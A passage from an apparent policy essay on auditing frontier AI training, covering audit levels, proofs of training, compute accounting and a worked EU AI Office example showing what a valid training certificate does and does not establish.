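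Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 3 is the first to include a proof of training, and they thought it might be possible by early 2027 if companies and governments soon invested heavily.

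That date would be hard to meet if the evidence had to be a zero-knowledge proof. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that even a deployable proof of concept for frontier training was about three years away. But level 3 auditors would have the training data and full access to the models, so the company would have less to hide from them. These auditors could replay a sample of the training steps, as in ReplayAudit, if the company had kept a suitable trace.

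Brundage and colleagues' levels suggest starting with tests and then adding training records, though they include no formula for weighing the two. A level 1 auditor tests the model but has only the company's description of how it was trained. At higher levels, auditors keep testing and add stronger training records. This order seems right for most safety questions, because a training record can't answer them without tests.

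The records become more important when an auditor worries about what the company has left out, because an auditor can test only the models it knows about. Brundage and colleagues want proof of training and compute accounting (a detailed record of how a company used its chips) to limit how much unexplained computation and how many models of unknown origin there could be. With good enough records, a level 3 auditor could report that the company had made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, which test scores could not establish.

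They also argue that a company could publish a zero-knowledge proof, so that nobody would need an independent auditor to confirm it. This is true of the statement being proved, but someone would still have to decide whether that statement was worth proving. A company could publish a valid proof that it had followed a training recipe that raised no concerns in the first place. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that audits in general have limited value if they only verify trivial claims, so they want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well.

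The Boeing 737 MAX shows why it matters who does the checking. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. By then, the US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers. Staff at an AI company that generates, checks and reports its own training record could face similar pressure. Having an outside auditor replay training steps would reduce that risk, provided the company didn't choose which steps were replayed.

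Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. A new hash would reveal further training, but an auditor would have to monitor system prompts and safety filters separately.

### A regulator's worked example

Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that it trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. It presents a certificate that the training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations and excluded a listed collection of papers on dangerous viruses. Assume that the certificate is valid and covers every training step, not a sample.

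The regulator may conclude three things:

- The committed weights came from the declared training steps and data.
- Those steps took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- The training data contained no exact copy of a listed paper.

It can't yet conclude that the model is below the EU's threshold. Suppose one trillion of the training tokens came from another model with 400 billion weights. That model wrote five trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best fifth. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so the total for generation is

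2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴

If the developer has kept the generated text private, all of this counts towards the legal total, which is then 10.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just over the threshold, although the certificate is correct. If the developer published all five trillion tokens, it could leave out the 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the same model would be below the threshold again.

The developer does not have to count the computation used to train the larger model either. If that model was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The smaller model may have gained a great deal from that training, so the legal total is an even weaker guide to what the smaller model can do.

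The larger model might also have been trained on the virus papers and paraphrased their findings. The developer could then have trained the smaller model on that text. The certificate would still be valid, because none of the listed papers was in the smaller model's training data. The table lists some conclusions the certificate may seem to support and what else the regulator would need before drawing them.

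| Conclusion the certificate does not support | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The legal total is below 10²⁵ operations | Records of all data generation and of any earlier training that counts |
| The developer has not trained a more powerful model in secret | An account of all the company's computing, checked by an outsider |
| The model learned nothing from the virus papers | A search of the data for paraphrases, and the training record of the model that generated text |
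| The model can't help someone make a dangerous virus | Expert tests with good prompts and tools, on a version without safety filters |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Repeated attempts to get around its safety training, on the finished product |
| The model is accurate enough for its intended use | Scores on fresh test data that match that use |
| Users get this model | A matching hash for downloads, or attestation for an API |

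Some of this evidence would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. A search for paraphrases may miss some, and tests can more easily show that a model has an ability than rule it out. Testers could reduce the uncertainty further by fine-tuning the model on virology and testing it again, since a user with the weights could do the same.

The regulator should probably ask for the data-generation records first, because they could settle whether the developer must notify the AI Office. It should test the model's knowledge of viruses whatever those records show. If the model does badly, the certificate gives a plausible reason, but the testers should still try better prompts. If it does well, the regulator can use the certificate to rule out exact copies of the listed papers as the source and can check the text from the larger model first. The Commission could also classify the model as a systemic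 risk because of its capabilities, even if its legal total was below 10²⁵.
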